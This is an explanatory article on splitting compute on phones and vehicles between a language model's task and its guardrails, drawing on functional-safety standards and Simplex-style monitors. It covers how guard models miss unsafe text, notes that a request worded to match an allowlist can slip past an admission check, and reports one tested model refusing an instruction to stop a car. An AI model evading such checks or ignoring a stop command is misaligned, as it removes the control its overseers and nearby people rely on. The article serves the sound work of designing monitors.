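# Dividing on-device compute between a language model's task and its safety checks

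## Where compute goes on a device that runs a language model

A language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. Its parameters, or weights, store what it has learned, and a model for a phone typically has a few billion of them. Most language models run in data centres. An on-device model runs on the user's phone, or on the computer inside a car, robot or industrial controller, so it works without a network connection and keeps private data local. Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes an on-device model with about 3 billion parameters, and the standard on-device model in the generation Apple introduced in 2026 is the same size.

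A device that runs a language model has a fixed amount of memory, processor time and energy, and its owner can't add a server when more is needed, as a data centre operator can. The task model and the guardrails share these resources. The task model is the language model that does what the user asked for, and a guardrail is any check that can stop a request, an output or a proposed action, or pass it on for review. A designer who gives more to one leaves less for the other. In cars and factories, safety standards limit the designer's choice further by requiring a safety function to reach a certain grade of rigour, called an integrity level. Dividing compute is also harder because it covers several resources, and a guardrail that uses a large share of one may use very little of another.

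### What is scarce

Memory capacity usually determines which models a device can run. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) puts the average phone at 8.5 GB for the year, with 12 GB common in expensive phones, 8 GB in mid-range phones and 4 GB in the cheapest. Prices for the newer type of phone memory were rising by about 80% in a single quarter, so manufacturers had little reason to add more. The operating system and the user's other apps also need room in this memory, so developers compress the model's weights, a step known as quantization. A 3-billion-parameter model takes up 6 GB at 16 bits per weight and 1.5 GB at 4 bits. Even 1.5 GB is a large share of what one app can use. litert-community's page for *Shieldstral-1.0-3B*, a guardrail model converted to run on phones, gives about 2.1 GiB as the practical limit on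 model data for an iPhone app with default permissions. Apple's larger 2026 model partly avoids the limit by keeping its 20 billion parameters in flash storage and activating between 1 and 4 billion of them, depending on the request. Flash is too slow to swap weights for every token, so the model selects a set once per prompt and revises it only occasionally.

Bandwidth is the rate at which data travel from memory to the processor. Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, measured 57 to 60 GB per second for the central processor (CPU) and the graphics processor (GPU) of a 2024 flagship phone. The neural processing unit (NPU), a circuit specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, reached about 40 GB per second through its direct path. All three share the same memory. The NPU was the fastest at arithmetic, peaking at about 16 trillion operations a second, compared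 with about 4 trillion for the GPU and less than 0.4 trillion for the CPU. The NPU reaches that peak only with low-precision numbers and large, regular blocks of work.

Heat also limits a phone, which has to shed it through its casing. *EnerInfer* (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model running continuously on a phone whose casing was already at 37 °C. At default settings, the phone generated 690 tokens in 40 seconds before reaching its temperature limit. With slower, energy-saving settings, it ran for 165 seconds and generated 1,784 tokens before reaching the limit. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) generated the same long answer twenty times on an iPhone 16 Pro, with a one-second rest between runs. The phone's speed fell from a peak of about 40 tokens a second to about 24, and the twenty answers used 5% of the battery. The lower speed is the relevant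 one for a device that runs checks and generates answers all day.

The last limit is how long the user will wait. A Raspberry Pi 5 with an add-on NPU ran the same model at a steady 6.9 tokens a second on under 2 watts, with no sign of overheating. At that speed a 500-token reply takes 72 seconds, which Tummalapalli and colleagues consider acceptable for summaries prepared in the background but far too slow for conversation.

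### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model works in two phases that are limited by different parts of the hardware. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2 × N × T operations for a prompt of T tokens. This estimate leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text. The processor uses each weight it fetches from memory for many tokens, so it spends less time fetching than calculating, and the speed of prefill depends on how fast it can do arithmetic.

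During decode the model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The processor has to go through the full set of weights for every token and, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, uses each weight only once before the next step, which leaves the arithmetic units idle. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RooflineBench*, put this into two formulas for the time that one token takes:

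- time for arithmetic = 2 × N / P, where P is the number of operations per second
- time for memory = N × b / B, where b is the number of bytes per parameter and B the bandwidth in bytes per second

Decode speed depends on which takes longer, the arithmetic or fetching the weights from memory. Decode needs 2 / b operations per byte fetched, where b is the number of bytes per weight, so 4-bit weights need 4. According to Bi and colleagues' figures, a Raspberry Pi 5 can perform about 9 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, and a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer common in robots, can perform about 20. Both therefore spend most of decode waiting for memory. Data centres reduce this waiting by decoding for many users together, so that one fetch of the weights serves all of them. A phone normally handles one query from one user at a time, and *MNN-AECS* (2025) concludes that on-device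 decode remains limited by memory for that reason.

The two phases can run fastest on different processors on the same chip. In the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), a 0.3-billion-parameter model on a recent Snapdragon chip read 3,403 tokens a second and wrote 138 through OpenCL, the usual way to use the GPU. On the CPU, it read 930 and wrote 251.

Studies differ on which phase takes longer. In the phone tests of *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), writing the answer took most of the total time, especially with larger models. *lm-Meter* (2025) found that prefill was the main bottleneck for throughput on devices. The length of the prompt relative to the answer probably explains some of the difference, and software explains some more. In Tummalapalli and colleagues' tests, a Samsung phone took 91 seconds to read a 258-token prompt, longer than it took to write the 646-token answer.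 This was because the testers had set the software to process the prompt in small pieces to keep the phone cool.

Unlike a task model, a guardrail model that reads a conversation and returns a one-word verdict spends almost all of its compute on prefill.

### Kinds of guardrail and where they act

A guardrail can act on the request before the task model starts, on the output before the user sees it, or on an action the task model proposes, such as sending a message or moving a robot's arm. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) treats the first two as separate decisions, admission and release, because each controls something the other cannot. It adds that omitting the admission check is in effect a decision to admit everything. Apple's framework for app developers covers all three points. According to WWDC Notes' *Explore prompt design and safety for on-device foundation models*,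 it screens instructions, prompts and tool calls (the task model's requests to run a function in an app) and filters the model's responses.

The most familiar guardrail is a guard model, a separate model trained to judge text. It can work at any of the three points, as long as the case it has to judge can be written down. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) reports that current open guard models have between 1 and 9 billion parameters, so some are larger than the task model they would check on a phone.

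A probe is a classifier much smaller than a language model. It reads the task model's activations, which are the lists of intermediate numbers that the model's layers produce as it processes text. The probe can judge the request once prefill has reached the layer it reads, and it can judge the output while the task model is still writing. It needs no second language model in memory, but it can use only what the task model has computed.

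A rule layer consists of fixed, hand-written conditions, such as blocked phrases, a list of permitted functions, or a maximum speed for a motor, and contains no learned model. Rules work better on proposed actions, which are often exact enough to test, than on free text, which an attacker can rephrase. Zhou and colleagues combine rules with a small guard model at the admission stage. Their system first admits any request that matches a list of harmless patterns, then rejects any remaining request flagged by either the blocking rules or the guard model. Checking the harmless list first reduces false alarms, but a harmful request worded to match that list would pass.

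Developers also train the task model itself to refuse certain requests. This adds no second model and no extra pass over the text, but it is the guardrail most exposed to changes in the task model. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that compression can change safety behaviour, and anyone with access to the weights can retrain the model. Apple's 2026 models combine safety training with separate guardrail models for different languages.

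### Misses and false alarms

A guardrail can fail in two ways. Its miss rate is the share of the cases it ought to stop that it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it stops. The test that litert-community ran on its phone-ready guard model shows how to work them out. The test set held 100 unsafe and 100 safe texts. The model caught about 96% of the unsafe ones, and about 78% of the texts it flagged were in fact unsafe, which gives roughly these counts:

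| | Check stops the text | Check lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe text (100) | 96 correct stops | 4 misses |
| Safe text (100) | 27 false alarms | 73 correct passes |

The miss rate is about 4% and the false alarm rate is about 27%. Changing the threshold would lower one rate and raise the other, so either rate alone is of little use for judging a guardrail.

Both also depend on the test set. da Cruz Filho and colleagues found that the public benchmarks they had gathered contained only unsafe prompts, so they could not be used to measure false alarms. They set aside 600 harmless prompts, many of which look like violations at first glance. An 8-billion-parameter guard model stopped 4.8% of them, and the smallest text-generating model trained to imitate it stopped 3.8%. These figures can't be used to rank the models against litert-community's, because they come from a different set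 of texts. Even a 4% false-alarm rate is high in daily use. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the guardrail stops about 40 harmless requests for every harmful one it could catch.

### A worked example

A hypothetical device has 60 GB per second of memory bandwidth and performs 2 trillion useful operations a second. It runs a task model of 3 billion parameters and a guard model of 1 billion, both at 4 bits. The user's prompt has 500 tokens and the answer has 200.

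Prefill of the 500-token prompt takes 2 × 3 billion × 500 = 3 trillion operations, or 1.5 seconds. For each token of the answer, the processor fetches 1.5 GB of weights, which takes 25 milliseconds; the arithmetic alone would take 3 milliseconds. A 200-token answer therefore takes 5 seconds, bringing the whole task to 6.5 seconds. The guard model then processes the prompt and answer together in one pass, which takes 2 × 1 billion × 700 = 1.4 trillion operations, or 0.7 seconds. Generating its one-token verdict adds less than 0.01 seconds.

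| Resource | Task model | Guard model | Guard relative to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 1.5 GB | 0.5 GB | 33% |
| Operations | 4.2 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 33% |
| Weights fetched from memory | about 300 GB | 0.5 GB | 0.2% |
| Time | 6.5 s | 0.7 s | 11% |

Spending "a tenth of the compute" on safety could therefore mean running this guard model or one less than a third of its size, depending on which resource the tenth refers to.

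The hypothetical device reads about as fast as real phones but writes somewhat faster. On the GPUs of three phones from 2024 and 2025, Cai and colleagues measured a 4-bit, 3-billion-parameter Llama model reading 225 to 358 tokens a second and writing 20 to 25, compared with 333 and 40 on the hypothetical device. At their measured speeds for that model and its 1-billion-parameter version, the task would take 9 to 12 seconds and the guard pass just under one, a share of about 8%. The guard pass's share of energy is similar. Their readings for one of the phones imply about 47 joules for the task and a little over 4 for the guard pass, because writing a token takes roughly eight times as much energy as reading one. These figures depend heavily on the processor, though. On an iPhone's CPU, litert-community's 3-billion-parameter guard model took about 1.8 seconds to process just 95 tokens.

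The tenth also depends on the lengths of the input and output. Suppose the same device reads a 2,000-token email thread and replies with a 20-token command. The task again takes 6.5 seconds, now nearly all of it prefill, but the guard pass takes 2 seconds, close to a third as long. A guard model therefore adds more time relative to the task when an assistant reads long documents and proposes short actions. It also takes longer if it writes out its reasoning. A hundred tokens of reasoning would add 0.8 seconds, more than doubling the time of the original check.

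Total time is also a poor guide to what the user notices. In the first example, the answer begins to appear after 1.5 seconds. If the guard model has to approve the prompt first, the wait grows to 2 seconds. If it has to approve the complete answer before the device shows any of it, the user waits 7.2 seconds.

A probe adds almost no compute. Each layer of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model passes on 3,072 numbers per token, and a probe that takes a weighted sum of them needs about 6,000 operations, a millionth of what the task model uses on the same token. A rule layer that compares a proposed action with a short list needs similarly little. A guard model needs far more compute than either, so it is justified only if it catches problems they miss.

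### Four views of the division

One view is that designers should run a separate checker, usually a guard model, on memory and processor time that the task model can never use, so that the check still works when the task model is wrong or busy. A second view is that the task model's own activations contain most of the information a check needs, so a probe can read them and leave nearly all the compute for the task. A third is that riskier cases should get more checking, typically through a cascade in which a small check runs on every case and passes the doubtful ones to a check that uses more compute. A fourth is that designers should limit what the device may do and enforce the limits with a rule layer, so that a missed case can do little harm.

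## How functional safety standards split a requirement between components

The safety standards for cars and industrial machinery contain explicit rules for dividing safety work between components. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, which means protection against hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Both grade safety functions by integrity level, and both let two independent components of a lower grade replace one of a higher grade. The rules divide engineering effort rather than processor time, but a designer's choice among them changes how much computing a system needs.

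### From a hazard to a grade

The grades of ISO 26262 are automotive safety integrity levels, or ASILs, and run from A (lowest) to D (highest). Below A comes QM, quality management, for functions that need only the maker's ordinary quality controls. To find the grade, engineers take one hazard in one driving situation and rate it on three scales:

- Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive.
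- Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and reflects how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous.
- Controllability runs from C1 to C3, and a higher number means that the driver and others nearby would find the harm harder to avoid.

A grid in the standard converts the three ratings into a grade. Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* reproduces it, and its 36 cells follow a simple pattern. The sum of the three numbers determines the grade:

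| Sum of the ratings | 6 or less | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | QM | A | B | C | D |

A hazard is graded D only if it has the worst rating on all three scales. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), a review for the US road safety regulator, gives the example of a car that takes a tight exit ramp with adaptive cruise control on. Because its front radar is limited, the car may not slow down enough and may hit the one ahead, so severity is rated S3. If engineers rate exposure at E3 and controllability at C2, the grade is B. If they decide that most drivers would react too late and choose C3 instead, the grade rises to C.

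The ratings are much less exact than the grid. Van Eikema Hommes points out that engineers often lack valid statistics on exposure and ask experts to estimate it, although people are poor at judging the odds of rare events. Controllability depends on details of the driver's controls and warnings that usually don't exist yet when engineers have to rate it. Van Eikema Hommes suggests using severity alone where good probabilities are missing, as the aviation software standard DO-178C does. This seems especially apt for a language model that controls part of a car, since such systems have almost no history. Mohan (2018) also observes in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* that automated driving removes the human driver as a fallback. This pushes controllability towards C3.

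Designers can also lower the grade by changing how or where the system is used. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) mentions giving a human the chance to intervene, which improves controllability, and keeping autonomous vehicles to dry, sunny regions, which reduces exposure. Limiting what a device may do can therefore make the requirement less strict before anyone adds a check.

The grade applies to a safety goal, a top-level requirement such as "the brakes must respond". Engineers derive more detailed requirements from the goal, and each inherits the highest grade among the goals it serves, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes. Components inherit grades in the same way, so a processor that runs both the music player and part of the braking system takes the braking grade unless engineers can separate the two.

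### The permitted splits

Decomposition is the main way to keep a high grade from spreading to every component. Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) allows engineers to replace one requirement with two redundant requirements, give each a lower grade if the rules permit, and assign them to sufficiently independent components. These are the permitted pairs, which Microchip, a chip maker, also lists in its guidance:

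| Original grade | Both components carry a grade | One component carries the whole grade |
|---|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D) | D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C) | C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B) | B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | none | A(A) + QM(A) |

Engineers may always choose higher grades than these. The letter outside the brackets is the grade they develop the component to, and the letter inside is the grade of the original safety goal. The letter inside never changes, even if they split a requirement again. In ISO's example, a D requirement becomes C(D) and A(D), and the C(D) then becomes B(D) and A(D).

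In *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements*, Azevedo, Parker and colleagues express the table as arithmetic. QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, and the grades of the parts must add up to at least the original grade. This check is a quick way to rule out a bad split, but a split can pass it and still be invalid.

Each of the two requirements must also satisfy the original one by itself. *Article #303* (sakurai, 2020) discusses a mistake that Ward and Crozier described in a 2012 paper on the abuses of decomposition. The original D requirement was that a failure of the wheel actuators must not leave the car without directional control. Someone had split it into a C(D) requirement for the front wheels to steer and an A(D) requirement for the rear wheels to steer. The letters add up correctly, but the rear wheels can't steer a car whose front wheels have jammed hard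 left. Both pairs of wheels also took commands from the same control unit, so they weren't independent either. Guardrails can fail in the same way. If a guard model covers violent content and a rule layer covers payments, neither backs up the other, so the two can't split a grade between them.

The letter in brackets is the original grade, and some obligations stay at that grade. Engineers have to integrate and test the two components together to the rules for D, even if both are B(D). The targets for random hardware failures also stay at D. FS Micro's *Article #56* applies this to a microcontroller with a QM(D) requirement. The microcontroller has no safety requirements for systematic faults, which are introduced through design, code or training, but it still has to meet the random-failure targets for D.

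### Sufficient independence

A guide to the standard's vocabulary by exida, a certification company, describes two ways that two components can fail together. In a common cause failure, one event or flaw makes both components fail, such as the loss of a shared power supply. In a cascading failure, one component's failure causes the other to fail. Components are independent if neither kind of failure can violate a safety goal. Freedom from interference is a weaker property because it rules out only cascading failures. On a shared chip, it depends mainly on how the system keeps the components' memory and processor time separate.

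Dependent failure analysis is the search for these connections. Engineers examine whatever the two components share, such as a clock, memory, an operating system, a supplier or a misunderstood specification, and remove each link or show that it leads to a safe state. The current edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, from December 2018, adds an annex on how to identify dependent failures. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sari and Reuss, 2019) explains that if the analysis doesn't show enough independence, both components take the original grade and the split achieves nothing. The paper also extends the analysis to shortcomings of the technology itself, which matters for learned components because two perception systems can both work as built and still overlook the same pedestrian.

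Two copies of the same software contain the same mistakes, so under ISO's text, duplication is generally not enough to lower a grade. Running one guard model twice would therefore not be enough. Using two guard models trained on the same data would at least require strong evidence that they don't have the same gaps.

In a cascade, a dangerous case that the first check wrongly clears never reaches the second. That one failure is enough to cause the harm, so the two checks can't share the grade for such cases. Azevedo and colleagues find single failures like this by listing the smallest combinations of failures that can cause a hazard. In a simplified electric braking system, they found 19 such combinations for "no braking", 18 of them pairs and one a single failure. The two components in each pair can share the D grade, but the component behind the single failure has to meet all of it. The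 lists get long for realistic designs. In *A study of automatic allocation of automotive safety requirements in two modes*, Parker, Godof and colleagues counted 11,573 combinations for six hazards in a four-wheel version of the system, and used software to find the cheapest valid set of grades.

### One hazard, two splits

Favaro and Piovesan (2011), in *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition*, follow one hazard through several of these options. A controller in a car reads sensors and commands an electric motor. The hazard is that the motor starts when it shouldn't, which is rated ASIL D in the risk analysis. The safe state is to have the motor switched off.

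At first, every part inherits the D rating, including the sensors, the processor with its software and the power circuit that drives the motor. The motor turns only if it receives three precisely timed signals, which a broken power circuit could not produce by accident, so the engineers can lower the power circuit and the motor to QM without decomposition. An unwanted start is dangerous only above a certain vehicle speed, so the engineers can also add a safety mechanism that reads the speed and disables the power circuit whenever the car exceeds that speed.

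Adding the mechanism doesn't lower any grades by itself. The engineers put it on separate hardware with its own clock and power supply, such as a programmable gate array, a chip whose logic the maker sets once. They decide against running it as separate software on the main processor because the two programs would share an operating system, memory and arithmetic circuits, which would make independence hard to show.

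This gives the split D(D) + QM(D). The small chip must meet the full grade, and the main processor's software needs only ordinary quality management. According to Favaro and Piovesan, the chip costs about a tenth as much as a full processor. It runs no software, so engineers can skip the standard's entire part on software development for it.

The alternative, B(D) + B(D), uses two similar processors with redundant functions, each able to prevent an unwanted start. Engineers develop both processors to grade B and write their programs differently enough that one mistake won't appear in both. Favaro and Piovesan consider this prohibitively expensive in both hardware and software.

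The cost scale that Azevedo and colleagues use gives the opposite ranking. They assign 20 units to a B component and 50 to a D, so B + B costs 40 and D + QM costs 50. But the scale depends only on the grade, not on the component's size, and they accept that it is not ideal for real designs. Meeting D on a chip that compares two numbers can cost far less than meeting B on a processor that runs a lot of software. The gap would be wider if the B component were a language model with billions of parameters.

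A third split, C(D) for the main processor and A(D) for the safety chip, came up because a project had to reuse an older safety chip. ISO's text, which appeared later the same year, instead recommends giving the higher grade to the safety mechanism, because it is usually smaller and simpler than the function it protects.

### Why two Bs don't multiply into a D

People often explain the table by saying that the failure probabilities of the two components multiply. Microchip gives this as one reason decomposition works, and leimao's *The Probability Behind Safety* uses the same product rule to assign grades. In the simplest version, two B components each fail dangerously once in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Multiplying the two rates gives 10⁻¹⁴, which looks far better than the D target of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

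The units are wrong, as sakurai notes, because multiplying two rates per hour gives a rate per hour squared. The product has to include the time over which both failures can build up. For a vehicle that runs for 10,000 hours, the corrected rate is:

10⁻⁷ × 10⁻⁷ × 10,000 = 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is ten thousand times worse than the first answer but still well within the target for D, so the units alone don't refute the explanation.

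The larger mistake is to apply this calculation to random hardware faults. Hardware wears out or breaks at random, and engineers can estimate how often. ISO 26262 sets targets for these faults, including one for the estimated rate at which they cause the hazard, as In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* describes it. Engineers may count redundancy when they calculate that rate. But under ISO's text, decomposition leaves the hardware targets unchanged, so the rate must still meet the D target when the requirement is split between two B components.

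Decomposition does lower the rigour required against systematic faults, which have no comparable failure rate to multiply. Van Eikema Hommes notes that software does not fail at random as hardware does, and Azevedo and colleagues describe the techniques for estimating software's failure probability as immature. Engineers therefore control systematic faults through the development process and leave them out of the hardware calculation, as Rajaram (2020) explains for chip makers. The pair B(D) + B(D) is best read as a judgement by the people who wrote the standard that two careful developments of different, independent components are acceptable in place of one very careful development.

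For the same reason, engineers can't start from the grade they would like. *Article #299* (sakurai, 2020) quotes Ward and Crozier's warning against this "building block" approach, in which someone tries to reach grade D by combining grade B elements without asking whether the architecture supports it. Engineers first need to find a redundant and independent way to meet the requirement, and then see what grades it allows.

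Language model guardrails are open to the same error. The phone-ready guard model that litert-community tested missed about 4% of unsafe texts. Two guard models with that miss rate would both miss the same text 0.16% of the time only if their misses were independent. If neither was trained on examples of a certain phrasing, both can miss it every time.

### IEC 61508 and aviation

IEC 61508 has a similar rule with different limits. It grades safety functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4 and gives each element a systematic capability, a number that reflects how well its development guards against systematic faults. Two sufficiently independent elements of capability N may together count as N + 1, so two elements of capability 2 can serve a SIL 3 function. Engineers can use an element this way only once, as Microchip points out, so four elements of capability 1 can't reach 3 in two steps. ISO 26262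 has no such limit, so in principle four independent A(D) components could meet a D goal if each could meet the requirement alone.

For random faults, IEC 61508 uses hardware fault tolerance, the number of faults a design can have and still perform its safety function. A design with a tolerance of 1 still performs that function after any single fault. The tolerance a design needs depends on the share of its failures that are harmless or quickly detected. Under one of the standard's routes, a complex chip with a share between 90% and 99% can serve up to SIL 2 alone, or up to SIL 3 with a redundant partner. SIL 4 requires a tolerance of at least 1.

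The benefit of a partner depends on how often both components fail for the same reason. The beta factor is the fraction of a component's failures that also affect its partner. Engineers estimate it with a scoring sheet in IEC 61508 that covers factors such as physical separation and differences in design. For logic hardware, the resulting values range from about 0.5% to 5%. In the earlier example, each component fails at 10⁻⁷ per hour, and independent failures disable both at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Even a beta of 2% adds shared failures at 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is twenty times the independent rate. Reducing either component's independent failures would then make almost no difference to the total.

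The scoring sheet covers only hardware, so it gives no value for two pieces of software that share a design mistake or two guard models trained on the same data. Getting such a value for guardrails requires measuring how often the checks miss the same cases.

Redundancy can also make a system stop more often. In an example from Microchip, two identical units must agree before the system acts, and each fails 200 times per billion hours. A failure of either unit prevents agreement, so the pair fails nearly 400 times in the same period. Guardrails have the same trade-off if any one of them can block a request. Each extra check may catch some of what the others miss, but it also adds its own false alarms.

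IEC 61508 ties each SIL to a range of failure rates, while ISO 26262 bases each ASIL on severity, exposure and controllability. The Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, lists ISO 26262's separation of grades from probabilities as a strength. This approach fits software better, since nobody has to invent a failure rate to assign a grade.

Aviation is stricter about the weaker component. ARP4754A, a guideline for developing aircraft systems, uses development assurance levels from A (highest) to E (lowest). Where several independent members would all have to fail to cause a catastrophe, developers can build either one member to level A or two to level B, with any others built to at least level C. For a learned component, the difference from ASILs is large, although Azevedo and colleagues say the aviation levels follow "slightly different rules". ISO 26262 lets one side of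 the split fall to QM, whereas ARP4754A requires substantial assurance even for a member with a level A partner.

### A learned component with a graded monitor

The D(D) + QM(D) split lets engineers use a component that can't meet any safety grade. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, explain why machine learning components fit this description. Under the standards, engineers should specify what the software should do for each class of input, trace every requirement to a part of the design, and test the internal logic. A trained network has no written rule for most inputs, and nobody can point to the parameters that implement a given requirement. After any retraining, engineers would have to validate the whole system again.

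Language models add a further difficulty because a car maker normally buys or downloads them and has little or no control over the training data and process. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, point out that this conflicts with the industry's practice of documenting a learned component from data collection to testing. The company that builds the product may be unable to get the evidence that even a low grade requires.

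Morikawa and Matsubara's first design concept avoids the problem by moving the grade from the learned component to an independent monitor. The monitor checks the component's output, or feedback from the motor or brake the component controls. If the monitor detects danger, it stops the component or substitutes a safe value. Engineers develop the monitor to the full grade the learned component originally had, and treat the learned component as not safety-related. They also have to analyse common cause and cascading failures between the two and remove the causes. For a language model that controls a robot arm, the monitor could be a rule layer on a separate chip that caps speed and force regardless of the model's output.

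Morikawa and Matsubara also consider using three or more different learned components, on the argument that three independent faults at once are too unlikely to need further measures. But they know of no method other than decomposition that would reduce the grade of each component. Each might therefore still need safeguards at the original grade, and the unsolved problem of providing them would then have to be solved for every component.

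The monitor works best when someone can state the danger precisely and the device has a simple safe state, as with the motor in Favaro and Piovesan's example. Steering a moving car is harder, as Feakins and colleagues found when they tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a language model turns spoken commands into vehicle control code. They ran four proprietary models on 30 commands each. Some answers took under 0.1 seconds, but some of the more capable models took many seconds, too long for safe steering. One model refused an instruction to stop. Feakins and colleagues left the safety monitor part of their safety argument for delayed steering incomplete because it was unclear how a monitor would operate.

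A timer could detect that a steering command is late, but the car still needs something to steer it afterwards. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* criticises the standard's tacit assumption that switching off a faulty function makes the vehicle safe, which doesn't hold for an automated vehicle on the move. Where switching off doesn't prevent the harm, the standard requires engineers to show that the independent components are sufficiently available. In practice, the car would need a second, simpler controller ready to bring it to a stop, and the stop command would need a path that bypasses the language model.

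### What the grades mean for compute

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes an ASIL as a degree of rigour. It determines such things as testing techniques and documentation, but it doesn't specify a share of the processor. In the motor example, the component with the whole D grade does almost no computing, and the processor that does nearly all of it is at QM. Allocating compute in proportion to grade would give most of it to the component that needs the least.

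The choice of split strongly affects how much compute the device needs. With D(D) + QM(D), the monitor needs only enough compute to test the safety requirement, which may be a few comparisons. With B(D) + B(D), each component has to be able to meet the requirement alone. If meeting it took a language model, the device would need two different ones. A second model of the same size would double both the memory for weights and the operations per request. Both models would also need evidence for grade B, which adding compute would not provide.

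Some methods for high grades use hardware directly. For handling software errors, ISO 26262 recommends independent parallel redundancy at grade C and highly recommends it at grade D, according to *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, and the parallel channel needs hardware to run on. If safety software shares a controller with QM software, the mechanism that separates them takes the highest grade on that controller. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry, warns that this mechanism can slow the system down, because the processor has to change its memory protection settings each time it switches between the two. The guideline advises minimizing interaction between the separated parts. This is easier with a monitor that checks each completed action than with one that exchanges data with the task model at every token.

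These rules favour small monitors. Engineers have to specify, review and test every part of a component with a D grade, so each function they add to it increases that work. A guard model with a billion parameters could replace the monitor in the D(D) + QM(D) split, but it would then have to meet the D grade. Its developers would face the same specification and testing problems that led them to treat the task model as QM, and giving the guard model more parameters or processor time would not solve them.

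## The case for a separate checker with reserved compute

Nobody can verify a task model with billions of parameters, so people who favour a separate checker put their trust in a second component that is small enough to examine thoroughly and has its own memory and processor time. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes such a "small trusted base" for autonomous cars, made up of a monitor that works while the car drives, the sensor hardware, the low-level control and the actuators. The base includes more than the monitor because a monitor is useless if its sensors are broken or its stop command never reaches the brakes.

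The idea comes from embedded engineering, where checkers of this kind are often tiny compared with the functions they guard.

### Simplex: a complex controller, a simple one and a switch

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) starts with components that engineers have to use but can't verify. One is a hospital patient who presses a button for more painkiller. Too much could be fatal, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Another is an aircraft's flight guidance system, which is too complex to certify above level C but sends steering commands to a level A autopilot.

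Sha explains the solution with a sorting program. Suppose a programmer has proved that a slow program sorts correctly but can't prove it for a fast one. The system keeps the two programs in separate virtual machines and works as follows:

1. The fast program rearranges the list through a small verified routine, which lets it move items but not add, change or delete them.
2. A timer gives the fast program as long as it promised to take.
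3. If the program finishes in time, the routine goes through the list once to check that the items are in order.
4. If they are, the system outputs the list. If the program was late or wrong, the slow program sorts the items instead.

The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that even a person could do the sorting. The check also takes little compute. For a million items, it compares each item with the next, which takes just under a million comparisons, while a good fast program needs about 20 million to sort them. But the fallback, Sha's slow program, is a bubble sort, which can need about 500 billion comparisons for the same list. If a designer reserved compute only for the check, the system would detect the failure and then miss its deadline.

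A controller for a machine is harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a given command is the correct one. The Simplex architecture instead checks whether a command would leave the machine in a state from which a simple controller could still keep it stable. A complex controller proposes the command, and a switch, called the decision module, predicts the resulting state. If that state passes the test, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise the switch rejects it and the simple controller takes over. The switch can be simpler than the complex controller because it only has to predict a state and test it against a boundary, not find the best command.

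Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the states that the secondary one can handle. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the result as a system with the safety of one algorithm and the features of another.

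The argument depends on three conditions that Sha states: faults in the complex part must not corrupt the simple part, the simple part must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. The timing condition is the reason to reserve compute. To protect the simple part, Sha's group was working on putting it directly into a programmable chip, where faults in the operating system can't affect it.

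In the original design, engineers have to trust both the simple controller and the switch. Mehmood (2021) presents a variant, Black-Box Simplex, that keeps the system safe even if the simple controller is also unverified. The simple controller supplies a sequence of commands, and the decision module stores a sequence to fall back on. Engineers then have less to trust, but the checker has more to compute because it has to check a plan rather than a single state.

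### Doer and checker

The doer/checker pattern, which Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University has promoted for autonomous vehicles, applies the same division to functions that include machine learning. The doer performs the task, and the checker keeps the doer within a safety envelope, the set of states that engineers accept as safe. In a self-driving car, the doer might search many possible paths and pick one, while the checker only tests whether the chosen path stays far enough from every obstacle.

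The checker can also be small because it can be crude, as long as it errs towards safety. A wide margin around each obstacle simplifies the geometry, but it means the car sometimes takes a longer route or avoids an alley only slightly wider than itself. Allowing the car into that alley would require a more exact calculation, and so more code at the checker's high grade.

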